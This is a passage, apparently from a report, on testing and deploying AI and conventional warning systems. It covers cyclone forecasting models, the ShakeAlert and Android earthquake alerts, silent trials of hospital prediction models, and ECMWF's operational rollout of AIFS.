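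There is a more promising version of the idea, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* reduces to simple arithmetic. The second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. A flood service could pair a learned forecast with a plain rule that sounds an alarm when a river gauge passes a mark. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the learned channel fails on a demand and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one contains any dangerous fault. A faultless channel does not fail even on hard inputs, so

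$$P(\text{both fail})\le p_A\,p_B$$

If $p_A$ is 1 in 100 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The assessor has to justify both numbers separately, and the argument covers only design faults. If both channels read the same gauge and the flood washes it away, neither will give a warning. The simple rule also gives less lead time than a forecast, so it may be an adequate fallback for closing a road but not for evacuating a hospital.

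The last option is to claim less. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which he and Strigini cite, did not let a safety analysis assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Even a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without failure to support by testing alone. For a warning system, a modest claim might be that it catches at least 90% of dangerous floods and that the town has some other protection when it misses one. Claiming less is probably the most useful option because it affects the protection the town builds as well as the assessor's report.

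### Replaying and simulating events

In a replay, testers feed recorded data through a system as if the data were arriving live. A replay contains real noise and complications that nobody would have thought to invent, and testers can repeat it with every new version of the software.

The main weakness of replaying past events is that testers use the same few events repeatedly. Once engineers have adjusted a system until it handles a famous disaster, a successful replay of that disaster is little evidence that the system will handle the next one. If the event was in a model's training data, the replay may test only whether the model memorized it. A replay can also be unrealistically clean, because archives may hold delayed data or later corrections that a live system would not have had in time.

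Simulation can produce test events that are missing from the historical record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to simulate "gray swans", extreme events that are physically plausible but that nobody has observed. The method starts with a recorded storm and a weather model that allows the effect of each small change in the starting state to be calculated. It then adjusts the starting state step by step until the forecast storm resembles a chosen disaster.

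Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. By slightly changing the starting state of a simulation, Hakim and Agrawal turned Fiona into a storm that struck the US East Coast from the sea, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. Hakim and Agrawal found similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

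An emergency service could use a simulated storm to check whether its warnings would go out in time. But the simulation does not show how likely such a storm is, and it is only as realistic as the model that produced it. If a learned model generates the storms and a similar model forecasts them, the two may agree because they share mistakes. Simulations also leave out broken sensors and lost messages unless testers add them.

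### Hiding the strongest storms

Withholding real events from a model's training data and then testing the model on them avoids part of this problem. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could learn from weaker cyclones how the strongest ones behave. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that took comparatively little compute to train, and 1979–2015 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

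The researchers prepared five versions of the training data:

- The full version contained everything.
- The no-cyclone version left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
- The random version was just as small, but it kept the strong cyclones and lost other weather instead.
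- The remaining two left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each training run took about a week on four specialised processors.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on the full data reached Category 5 strength, which the researchers defined as a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first. Their pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five days, while Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the ERA5 figure as 960 hPa.

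The pattern was the same across all 20 storms. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken toward the range covered by that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated weather had become unstable and was about to break down. The output gave forecasters no warning that the storm was beyond what the model had been trained on.

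Models trained on the random version did about as well as those trained on all the data, so having a quarter less data was not the cause.

Ordinary tests would have missed the failure. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did. A check for physical consistency would have missed it too. Wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone should balance in a known way, but they did not in forecasts from models trained either with or without strong cyclones. The forecasts that got Lee's strength nearly right were no more consistent with physics than the ones that got it badly wrong.

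Models trained on strong cyclones in one ocean could partly forecast them in another. Even without any strong western Pacific storms in their training data, the models predicted that all 13 tested storms there would intensify, and they forecast 3 of them about as well as the fully trained models did. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low, because a different physical process drives them. To judge whether an event is new to a model, a service should therefore check whether anything that works in the same way has occurred anywhere in the training data, because the local record alone can make the event seem more or less new than it is.

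The experiment is a limited guide to today's models. FourCastNet is older than GenCast and FGN, the probabilistic models that did well on record heat. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the newer models reproduce the wind-pressure relationship in their fine-tuning data, after adjusting for differences in the overall distributions. But they tested finished models, whose training data included strong storms, so their study does not answer Sun and colleagues' question.

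Removing the storms also forced the models to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, whereas a model in use today has seen many Category 5 storms and may need to go only slightly beyond them. A fairer test of such a model would remove only the few strongest storms at first, then widen the gap in steps and record where the forecasts begin to fail. The tested model would still differ from the one in service, which its developers would train on all the data. Withholding storms therefore tests a way of learning, and a service has to assume that its own model learned in the same way. Sun and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate to unseen extremes, and their results justify that.

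### ShakeAlert and the earthquake that never happened

Earthquake warning systems must handle events that are rare and leave very little time for a warning. An earthquake sends out a fast wave that does little damage and a slower one that does more. Sensors near the source detect the fast wave, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and the system sends alerts meant to reach people before the slower wave does.

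ShakeAlert, which USGS operates on the US West Coast, appears to be conventional software rather than machine learning. It combines three algorithms. EPIC treats the earthquake as a single point, FinDer estimates the extent of the ruptured fault, and GFAST-PGD uses measurements of how far the ground has moved. ShakeAlert is still a useful case because a learned detector would depend on the same kinds of sensors and communications.

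On 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in northern California tested the system. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what each part did in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. Fifteen seconds after the earthquake began, EPIC produced the first estimate, magnitude 5.6. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so this estimate implied less than a hundredth of the true energy. FinDer began contributing three seconds later, but GFAST-PGD never met its threshold for doing so. About five million alerts went to phones. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place.

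This counts as a hit in the two-by-two table, but it was partly luck. An early false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate, which kept the magnitude estimate accurate too. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed the problem. Lux and colleagues list the handling of false triggers among the issues that the earthquake revealed.

Almost exactly a year later, on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones through the federal emergency system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Some of the phones were hundreds of kilometres away in the San Francisco Bay Area. USGS quickly cancelled the alert.

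USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains the false alert. The software had read signals from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as one earthquake. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was itself faulty, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The system had safeguards against such signals, but USGS found them "insufficient in this case".

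Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible safeguard, but it has the same weakness as a second channel. Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a one in a thousand chance of a large false reading in any given minute. Five independent stations would all give false readings in the same minute about once in two billion years. If three of them share a link that also has a one in a thousand chance of failing, only the link and the other two stations have to fail together, which would happen about once in 1,900 years. A large network has many groups of stations where this could happen, so the first false alert would come sooner still.

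The system's earlier record could not have ruled out this false alert. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* quotes the MyShake team as saying that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. A USGS official called the incident the first completely false alert of its kind, although some earlier alerts had gone to more people than they should have. By the 3/*n* rule, six years without such an alert shows only that they occur less than about once every two years, which is a much weaker claim than users may have assumed. With one false alert on the record, the bound rises to about once every 15 months.

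The 170 alerts also provide little evidence about great earthquakes. MyShake sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher, and earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. On average, 170 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher would include fewer than one of magnitude 7 or higher. The count also leaves out any earthquake for which the system should have sent an alert but did not.

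Replaying recorded earthquakes would not have exposed the Carson City problem unless a recording happened to contain a failing link. Testers can add such faults deliberately. They could take data from a quiet day, corrupt the feed from several stations that share a connection, add a noisy station in a town, and see whether the software declares an earthquake. The signals from December 2025 are now a valuable test case too.

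The same tests have to include real earthquakes, because a stricter safeguard delays alerts. USGS intends to prevent further false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast. If the software waited five more seconds for confirmation, damaging waves travelling at about 3.5 km a second would cover another 17 km before anyone received an alert. The people in that extra distance are close to the source, where the shaking is worst. The right balance between speed and avoiding false alerts also depends on how the public responds to false alerts, so engineers cannot set it alone.

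### Android phones and the 2023 Türkiye earthquakes

Many countries have no dense network of seismometers, so Google uses the small motion sensors in phones, which also detect when someone turns the screen. In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) explains that a stationary phone that feels an earthquake's fast wave sends a signal and its rough location to a server. According to Physics World, the server declares an earthquake once a possible source fits the signals with high enough confidence. Google's engineers say they improve their detection algorithm, which may not use machine learning, after studying each event.

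The system sends a "BeAware" alert for light shaking and a "TakeAction" alert, which takes over the screen and plays a loud sound, for stronger shaking. It uses the estimated magnitude to work out how far the strong shaking should reach, and so who gets which alert.

On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye before dawn, and a second very large one followed about nine hours later. More than 55,000 people died. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the first epicentre could have received Google's TakeAction alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but Google sent only 469. Google also sent about half a million BeAware alerts, which would not have woken most people who were asleep.

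The phones had detected the earthquake, but the system estimated its magnitude at only 4.9, as Thubron reports in *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*. That estimate was 2.9 too low, a factor of more than 20,000 in energy, and it shrank the area marked for the loud alert. Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) reports that the system underestimated the second earthquake too.

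Summary figures can hide a failure of this kind. Google's *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports in its abstract an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month, with magnitudes from 1.9 up to "M 7.8 in Türkiye". The Türkiye earthquake was the system's worst failure, but a count of detections includes it as a success. Stogaitis also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. This is an improvement for ordinary earthquakes, but one error of 2.9 among thousands of earthquakes hardly changes a median.

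User feedback has a similar limitation, because Google attached its survey to the alerts and people who should have received one but did not could not answer. The survey can therefore measure late and unnecessary alerts but cannot count missed ones. Of the people who responded, 85% had felt shaking, and 36% had received the alert before the shaking began, 28% during it and 23% after it. Stogaitis adds that 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents found the alerts very helpful.

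Google told the BBC after an investigation in 2023 that the system had "performed well", but it has since acknowledged the failure. Eastern Eye's *Google apologises after earthquake alert failure* reports that Google simulated the earthquake again and updated the algorithm to handle large magnitudes better. Any developer should do this, and nobody should use the revised algorithm if it still fails on the Türkiye data. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the engineers knew which earthquake the new version had to get right. They could make the test harder by adjusting the algorithm to other large earthquakes and replaying Türkiye only at the end. Even then they would have only one or two great earthquakes to test on, and getting two out of two right is compatible with a miss rate of 78%.

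New earthquakes give a more independent check. In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Marmara Ereğlisi in north-western Türkiye. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected it within 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, though people near the source had less. The team puts the share of true positives at 90% and precision, the share of alerts that were correct, at 99%.

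These are good results, and they come from Google's own researchers, who have the data. But a magnitude 6.2 earthquake releases about 1/250 of the energy of a 7.8, and the fault in 2023 was in how the system handled a very large earthquake. The 2025 success shows that the system can work quickly on a wide scale, but it was not a live test of the revised magnitude estimate for great earthquakes.

### From sensor to telephone

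At Carson City the delivery system worked as designed, but it delivered a false message. In Türkiye detection worked, but the message that most people needed did not go out. The Carson City system would have passed a test of delivery alone, and the system in Türkiye would have passed a test of detection alone.

Testing stages separately can also make the whole chain look more reliable than it is. If five stages each fail in just under 1% of events, and in different events, the whole chain can fail in nearly 5%. To keep the chain's failure rate below 1%, each stage's rate has to be about 0.2%, and showing that takes roughly 1,500 events per stage without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. It is better to test the stages separately to find faults and to test the complete chain to judge performance.

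| Stage | What can go wrong | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A faulty instrument or local noise looks like an earthquake | Replay real noise and add sensor faults |
| Communications | Several stations fail together | Cut, delay or corrupt a shared link during a replay |
| Size estimate | A great earthquake looks moderate | Replay large earthquakes that engineers did not use for tuning, and simulate larger ones |
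| Delivery | A phone has no connection, or its owner has turned alerts off | Send a drill message and count the phones that show it |
| Time of arrival | The alert comes after the shaking | Compare the time on each phone with the shaking at that place |

The person who receives a warning on their phone is also part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that an alarm's contribution to risk depends on its false and missed alarms, how it presents warnings, and the training of its operators. They concluded that assessing a replacement would be relatively easy only if it copied the old alarm almost perfectly. A new detector that saves three seconds but sends an unfamiliar message could leave people less safe if they take five seconds to work out what it means.

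Drills are the easiest tests to repeat often. A great earthquake may not come for a century, but a service can send a clearly marked test message every year, both at night and by day, and measure how many phones sound the alarm and how long they take. The service should base its list of phones that ought to respond on the population at risk, because counting only the phones that reply would overlook the people it failed to reach.

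## What can be learned by running a new system silently beside the old one?

In shadow mode, a new system runs on the live data it would have in service, so it is tested on events as they occur. Replays, simulations and drills use events that testers chose or staged. Because the new system's output is hidden, its mistakes do no harm, but nobody benefits from its correct alerts.

Weather centres run new models beside old ones, but the fullest accounts of silent trials come from hospitals. A 2026 review led by Lana Tikhomirov found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, as Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) note in *STEP*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that hospitals ran these trials in very different ways and that some reported measures with no clinical use. No formal guidelines exist yet, but an international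 project called CANAIRI is developing them.

### How a silent trial works

One example is a 90-day trial of P-WIN, a machine-learned model, in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *P-WIN deployment*). P-WIN uses 550 items from a patient's record, such as drugs and laboratory results, to estimate the risk of a critical event. The team counted four kinds of event: resuscitation after cardiac arrest, connection to a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs, an emergency dose of adrenaline, and the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube.

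A trial of this kind has six steps:

1. Freeze the model. The team fixes one version, with its settings and alert threshold. If developers retrain the model halfway through, the results describe two different systems, each tested for half the time.
2. Connect the live data. P-WIN collected new data from the hospital's record system every 30 minutes and calculated a new risk for each patient.
3. Log every output with its time, including failures. Campanella and colleagues built STEP, a program that runs silent trials of AI models for microscope slides, and used it at three institutions. It gives each combination of slide and model version its own identifier, so a repeated search cannot add a second result by accident. If a run fails and someone retries it, the retry gets a separate entry.
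4. Hide the output. The Philadelphia team kept P-WIN's predictions on a research server and sent nothing to clinicians. A nurse who glimpsed a high score might act on it and change the outcome.
5. Collect outcomes from sources that do not depend on the model. In Philadelphia these were a cardiac arrest database, an intensive care registry and medication records.
6. Compare the results with criteria fixed beforehand. P-WIN's alert threshold was the one that had caught 80% of events in records from 2021–2022. An alert counted as a hit only if it came between 1 and 24 hours before the event.

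The criteria should also define what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a system can nearly always find some measure on which the system did well.

### What live data reveal

Historical tests usually use data from a research database, which is tidier than the data a live system receives. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this difference on a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. They ran the model silently at the University of Michigan for a year, covering 26,864 hospital stays.

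The researchers scored the model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the infection than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.767 in the live run, compared with 0.778 in a historical test on the previous year's patients.

To explain such a gap, researchers can wait until the research database contains the same patients' records, then run the same model on them again. Any difference between the live scores and the later ones must come from the data supply. If results differ between the two years when both use data from the research database, that points to changes in patients or their care. Ötles and colleagues found that the data supply was the main cause. Engineers can often fix such problems, unlike changes in who falls ill.

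Delays in recording data can also cause leakage, where a model's training or test data includes information from the future. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 but enters it at 13:00 with a 10:00 timestamp. A historical test of the model's 11:00 prediction will include the reading, although a live system would not have had it.

Leakage is easy to overlook. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026) reports a historical study whose researchers found that some inputs dated from after the moment of prediction. They had also connected two laboratory measurements to the wrong source. None of these faults produced an error message. A live run rules out leakage into the test, because later data do not exist yet, provided that evaluators score the logged outputs rather than recalculating them later.

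Live data may also be missing. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (2024) reports that key inputs for a leukaemia model were missing more often than expected when a team connected it to a Danish record system. A model that looked good on historical data may even prove useless on live data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. Its score fell from 0.90 on historical data to 0.50 on live data, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the image format and the proportions of left and right kidneys affected had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data.

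Some models perform as expected. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will have a long stay. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, the model was right 77.6% of the time, in line with its earlier tests. P-WIN caught 73% of events live, compared with 80% on historical records, but with 99 events the difference could be due to chance.

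A live run also shows whether the system keeps working. A typical P-WIN update took about eight minutes, but 18 updates, or 0.4%, took longer than the 30 minutes available. Requests to the record system sometimes failed, and P-WIN then used the last stored data if it had any. A patient's risk could therefore look steady either because the patient was stable or because no new data had arrived. The log should record which was the case. Evaluators should count an event during an outage as a miss if there was no earlier alert.

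A silent run also lets a hospital count the alerts before staff have to answer them. P-WIN produced an average of 0.21 alerts per patient per day. If that average applied to every bed, a unit with 96 patients would get about 20 alerts a day. Only 4% of alerts came 1 to 24 hours before an event, so fewer than one of those 20 would be a correct warning.

Hospitals cannot simply copy each other's alert thresholds. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four US health systems in the study had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. If the first had used a threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and only a local test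 would have revealed this.

### Comparing two systems on the same events

Because both systems face the same events, evaluators can compare them case by case. Suppose a silent trial covers 20 events:

| | Old system caught it | Old system missed it |
|---|---|---|
| New system caught it | 14 | 4 |
| New system missed it | 1 | 1 |

The new system caught 18 of the 20 events (90%) and the old one caught 15 (75%). The evidence for an improvement is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the systems both caught or both missed 15 of the events, and only the other five help show which is better.

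If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided sign test asks how often five tosses would split at least as unevenly as four to one, in either direction:

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{5}{4}+\binom{5}{5}}{2^5}=\frac{12}{32}=0.375$$

Chance alone would produce such a split in more than a third of trials. The trial was also too small to show that the two systems are equally good.

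Five disagreements were too few to meet the usual standard of *p* below 0.05. Even if all five had favoured the new system, *p* would have been 0.0625. At least six are needed, and with only six, all would have to favour the same system. If the new system wins four disagreements out of five, the trial needs about 20 disagreements to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. One event in four produced a disagreement here, so 20 disagreements would take about 80 events. If the first 20 events took three months, the whole trial should last about a year.

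The length of a trial should therefore depend on the expected number of disagreements rather than on calendar time alone. Good systems need longer trials because they disagree less often. If the two systems disagreed on one event in 20, collecting 20 disagreements would take 400 events.

The Philadelphia trial had enough events to show a difference. The researchers compared P-WIN with the unit's existing rule-based warning tool and with staff meetings held every 12 hours to identify patients at high risk during the next shift. They used McNemar's test, which is also based on the cases where the methods disagreed.

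| | Events caught | Alerts followed by an event | Alerts per patient per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-WIN | 73% | 4% | 0.21 |
| Existing tool | 39% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Staff meetings | 23% | 10% | not applicable |

P-WIN caught many more events than the existing tool, but it also sent more alerts. When the researchers raised its threshold until both sent alerts equally often, P-WIN caught 61% of events, so about a third of its original lead over the existing tool had come from alerting more often. The comparison with staff is less direct, because staff also used the meetings to look for dangers that P-WIN was not designed to predict.

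The 99 events happened to only 62 patients, so they were not independent tests. P-WIN caught the first event in 36 of the 62 patients, or 58%, which implies that it caught nearly all of the 37 later ones. A second crisis in a child who has just had one is easier to predict and less of a surprise to staff, so the 58% is probably a better guide to how often P-WIN would warn staff of a crisis they did not already expect.

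Running the old system live and the new one silently can also put the old one at a disadvantage, because when staff prevent an event after a live alert, that alert is not counted as correct. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems had already switched to the updated model and kept the original running silently, so any such disadvantage fell on the updated model. Its AUROC over 227,091 hospital encounters was still higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

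Live alerts could also have improved the new model's results, because the researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction. A hospital still learns more if it swaps the live and hidden systems partway through a trial than if it keeps the same system hidden throughout.

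### What a silent trial cannot show

Some outcomes take too long to become known during a silent trial. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested software that decides which X-rays radiologists should read first, running it silently at seven English hospital trusts. It processed 13,802 X-rays in two months, but the researchers could not wait long enough to learn which patients had cancer. Instead, they used 1,282 past cases to estimate how many cancers the software would catch, assuming that 1% of the new patients had a cancer visible on X-ray.

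The live data did answer a practical question about workload. The software can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which of them should move an X-ray up the queue:

| Abnormalities chosen | Past cancers caught | New X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

They chose 32. Choosing 41 would have caught about one more cancer in 70 but put another sixth of all X-rays into the priority queue. The past cases included only cancers where the original report had mentioned an abnormality, so the study does not show whether the software finds tumours that radiologists overlook. Its authors include staff of the software's developer.

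When the final outcome takes a long time to appear, *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with it. For chest X-rays, this might be whether a radiologist asked for an urgent scan. But that measures agreement with radiologists, so if only the software found a tumour, it would count as a false alarm.

A silent trial also cannot show how people will respond to alerts. Nurses might ignore P-WIN's alerts because so few precede an event, or they might check those patients more often and neglect others. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that once staff act on a prediction, the evaluation must test whether the whole way of working improves outcomes. This requires comparing patients whose carers receive the alerts with similar patients whose carers do not, ideally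 in a randomised trial.

Silent data can at least show whether an alert would have told staff anything new. Even an accurate alert would be of little use if it usually came after doctors already suspected the illness. Wong and colleagues compared the time of each sepsis alert with the time of the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The updated model's correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system.

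Rare events are the other large gap. P-WIN caught all four cases in which a patient needed the heart-lung machine, but by the calculation used earlier for clean records, four out of four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. The trial also ran only from January to April, so it could not show how well P-WIN performs on illnesses that are common at other times of year. Testers can fill some of these gaps by replaying rare events through the same frozen version of the model.

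### When a hidden alert may be right

The hidden output may eventually suggest that someone is in danger when the people looking after them seem unaware of it. In Philadelphia, P-WIN caught about 33 more events than the existing tool, and its earliest alert within the 24-hour window typically came 15 hours ahead. Staff had no chance to act on those alerts, and nobody knows whether they could have prevented any of the events.

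*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar situation outside medicine. Researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while an existing programme distributed rental assistance as before. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The list overlapped little with the people the programme was targeting.

Running a new system silently is justified because nobody yet knows whether it is right. The researchers could not have identified the 22 people who would need help, and helping them might have taken money from others in equal need. If the Philadelphia team had phoned the ward about every alert, it would have made around 20 calls a day, nearly all about children who were not about to have a critical event. Patients in a silent trial still receive their usual care.

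This argument weakens as evidence accumulates during the trial, and it is also weaker when a person can quickly check the output. A doctor has little to verify in a risk score of 80%, but if software marks a possible tumour on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the image again within minutes. Keeping quiet about a visible tumour that the original report missed would be hard to defend.

Ethical oversight of silent trials is often light because the output does not affect anyone's care. The Philadelphia hospital's review board classed the study as exempt and waived consent. The English X-ray study was run as a service evaluation, so it did not need formal ethical approval. Its team anonymised the results before analysing them, so an analyst who noticed something alarming could not have traced it to a patient. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes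 somewhat stricter oversight for US researchers. Their ethics board can usually use a faster form of review, but it must decide whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, further requirements apply.

A team should decide before the trial starts whether to disclose any of the new system's findings. If it will, the protocol should specify which outputs qualify, who checks them and how quickly. For example, an independent radiologist could review the most serious X-ray findings each day and contact the hospital if the original report had missed one. The alert would still count in the evaluation because it was logged before anyone intervened, but evaluators would have to report that patient's outcome separately.

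The protocol should also specify when the team will end the silent trial early. It might allow one look at the results halfway through and require much stronger evidence than usual to stop then, since every extra look raises the odds that the new system will seem better by chance.

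## How does an AI system take over operational duty? The case of weather forecasting

A silent trial ends with a decision about whether people should start to rely on the new system. If the answer is yes, the organisation that runs the system takes on new duties, even though the software may not change. Weather centres in Europe and the United States took this step with AI models in 2025, and many of the documents are public.

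### What changes on the day

When ECMWF made its AI model AIFS operational, its Director of Forecasts and Services, Florian Pappenberger, said that an operational system is openly available and has round-the-clock support (ECMWF, 2025). If forecasts stop arriving at night, someone is on duty to deal with it. A national weather service can therefore build its own products on the output, which would be unwise with an experiment that might stop at any time.

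The live system also comes under change control, which means that nobody alters it without testing, approval and notice to users. Even a small change unrelated to forecast accuracy can disrupt users' programs. When ECMWF upgraded its AI ensemble in May 2026, part of the file names changed from capital to lower-case letters for some users. A program that looked for the old names would have found no forecast.

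The organisation also needs a fallback. ECMWF has long had one for its computers. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) explains that the centre had two identical computer clusters and kept its forecasts small enough for either cluster to finish them on time. This protects users from a broken computer but not from a faulty model, which would make the same mistakes on the second cluster. To protect against a faulty model, the centre needs a different model or an earlier version of the same one.

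A service can go back to an earlier version only if that version still works with today's input data, users' programs can still read its output, and somebody has the authority to order the switch without waiting for a meeting. Rehearsing the switch is the only way to check all this.

### AIFS from experiment to service

ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023 and published the forecasts. Unlike a hospital's silent trial, this parallel run was public, and anyone could use the output at their own risk. On 25 February 2025, after 16 months, version 1.0.0 replaced version 0.2.1 and became operational.

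Much of the experience from those 16 months therefore came from earlier versions. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, ECMWF released version 1.1.0 on 27 August 2025 to correct a precipitation problem in the first operational version, which had been in service for six months. A long public trial provides good evidence about outages and the general approach, but the version that goes live also needs to be tested.

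The pre-operational model also had trouble with rain. It often predicted slightly negative amounts and too much drizzle, and it sometimes predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. In version 1.1.0, a final step in the network sets negative rainfall to zero, and the model predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total so that it cannot exceed the total. Precipitation forecasts improved by about one day of lead time. Most of this improvement came from the limit on total rainfall, because when the developers retrained the model without that limit, its precipitation forecasts were about as good as the pre-operational model's.

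ECMWF presents such results as scorecards, which are grids of coloured cells that each compare two systems on one variable, region and lead time. Version 1.1.0 was about 4–6% better than the pre-operational version. In the medium range it also gained 12 to 24 hours over the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), so its six-day forecast was about as accurate as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. But these overall results do not show its weakness in heavier rain, which is what a flood service most needs to know about. It predicted more than 10 mm of rain in a day too rarely and scored below IFS on those falls.

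The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, became operational later in 2025. Lang and Magnusson compared it with the physics-based ensemble over a year of forecasts:

| Quantity | AIFS ENS compared with the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|
| Most conditions in the upper air | Better, by up to 25% |
| Temperature 2 metres above ground | Better at all lead times |
| Rain and snow over 24 hours | Better in the first half of the 15-day forecast |
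| Wind 10 metres above ground | Worse |
| Temperature about 16 km up | Worse |

The near-surface results in the table compare forecasts with weather station readings. At short lead times, AIFS ENS could look worse than the physics-based ensemble when ECMWF checked both against IFS's own estimate of the state of the atmosphere, but the disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF checked them against observations.

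Lang and Magnusson also list faults that users should expect. After the seventh day, the model sometimes predicts unrealistic cold in high places and around the Red Sea. It also produces traces of rain in deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours. These traces could add up to almost 6 mm over a 15-day forecast, which might mislead someone monitoring a drought.

In April 2025, a storm brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles predicted too little, and AIFS ENS was further off, probably in part because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with about 9 km for IFS. Later that month, AIFS ENS predicted the temperatures in a French heatwave more accurately than IFS did. Neither case is strong evidence about the next storm or heatwave, but together with the scorecard they help users decide which system to consult. A wind farm operator,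 for example, had good reason to keep using the physics-based IFS ensemble, and could do so because ECMWF ran both.

### Why ECMWF cannot simply switch off the old system

Like IFS, AIFS starts from an analysis, which combines observations with a short IFS forecast. About 60 million satellite observations are not enough on their own, because they leave gaps and many satellites measure radiation rather than temperature or wind. AIFS would therefore have no analysis to start from if ECMWF switched off IFS entirely.

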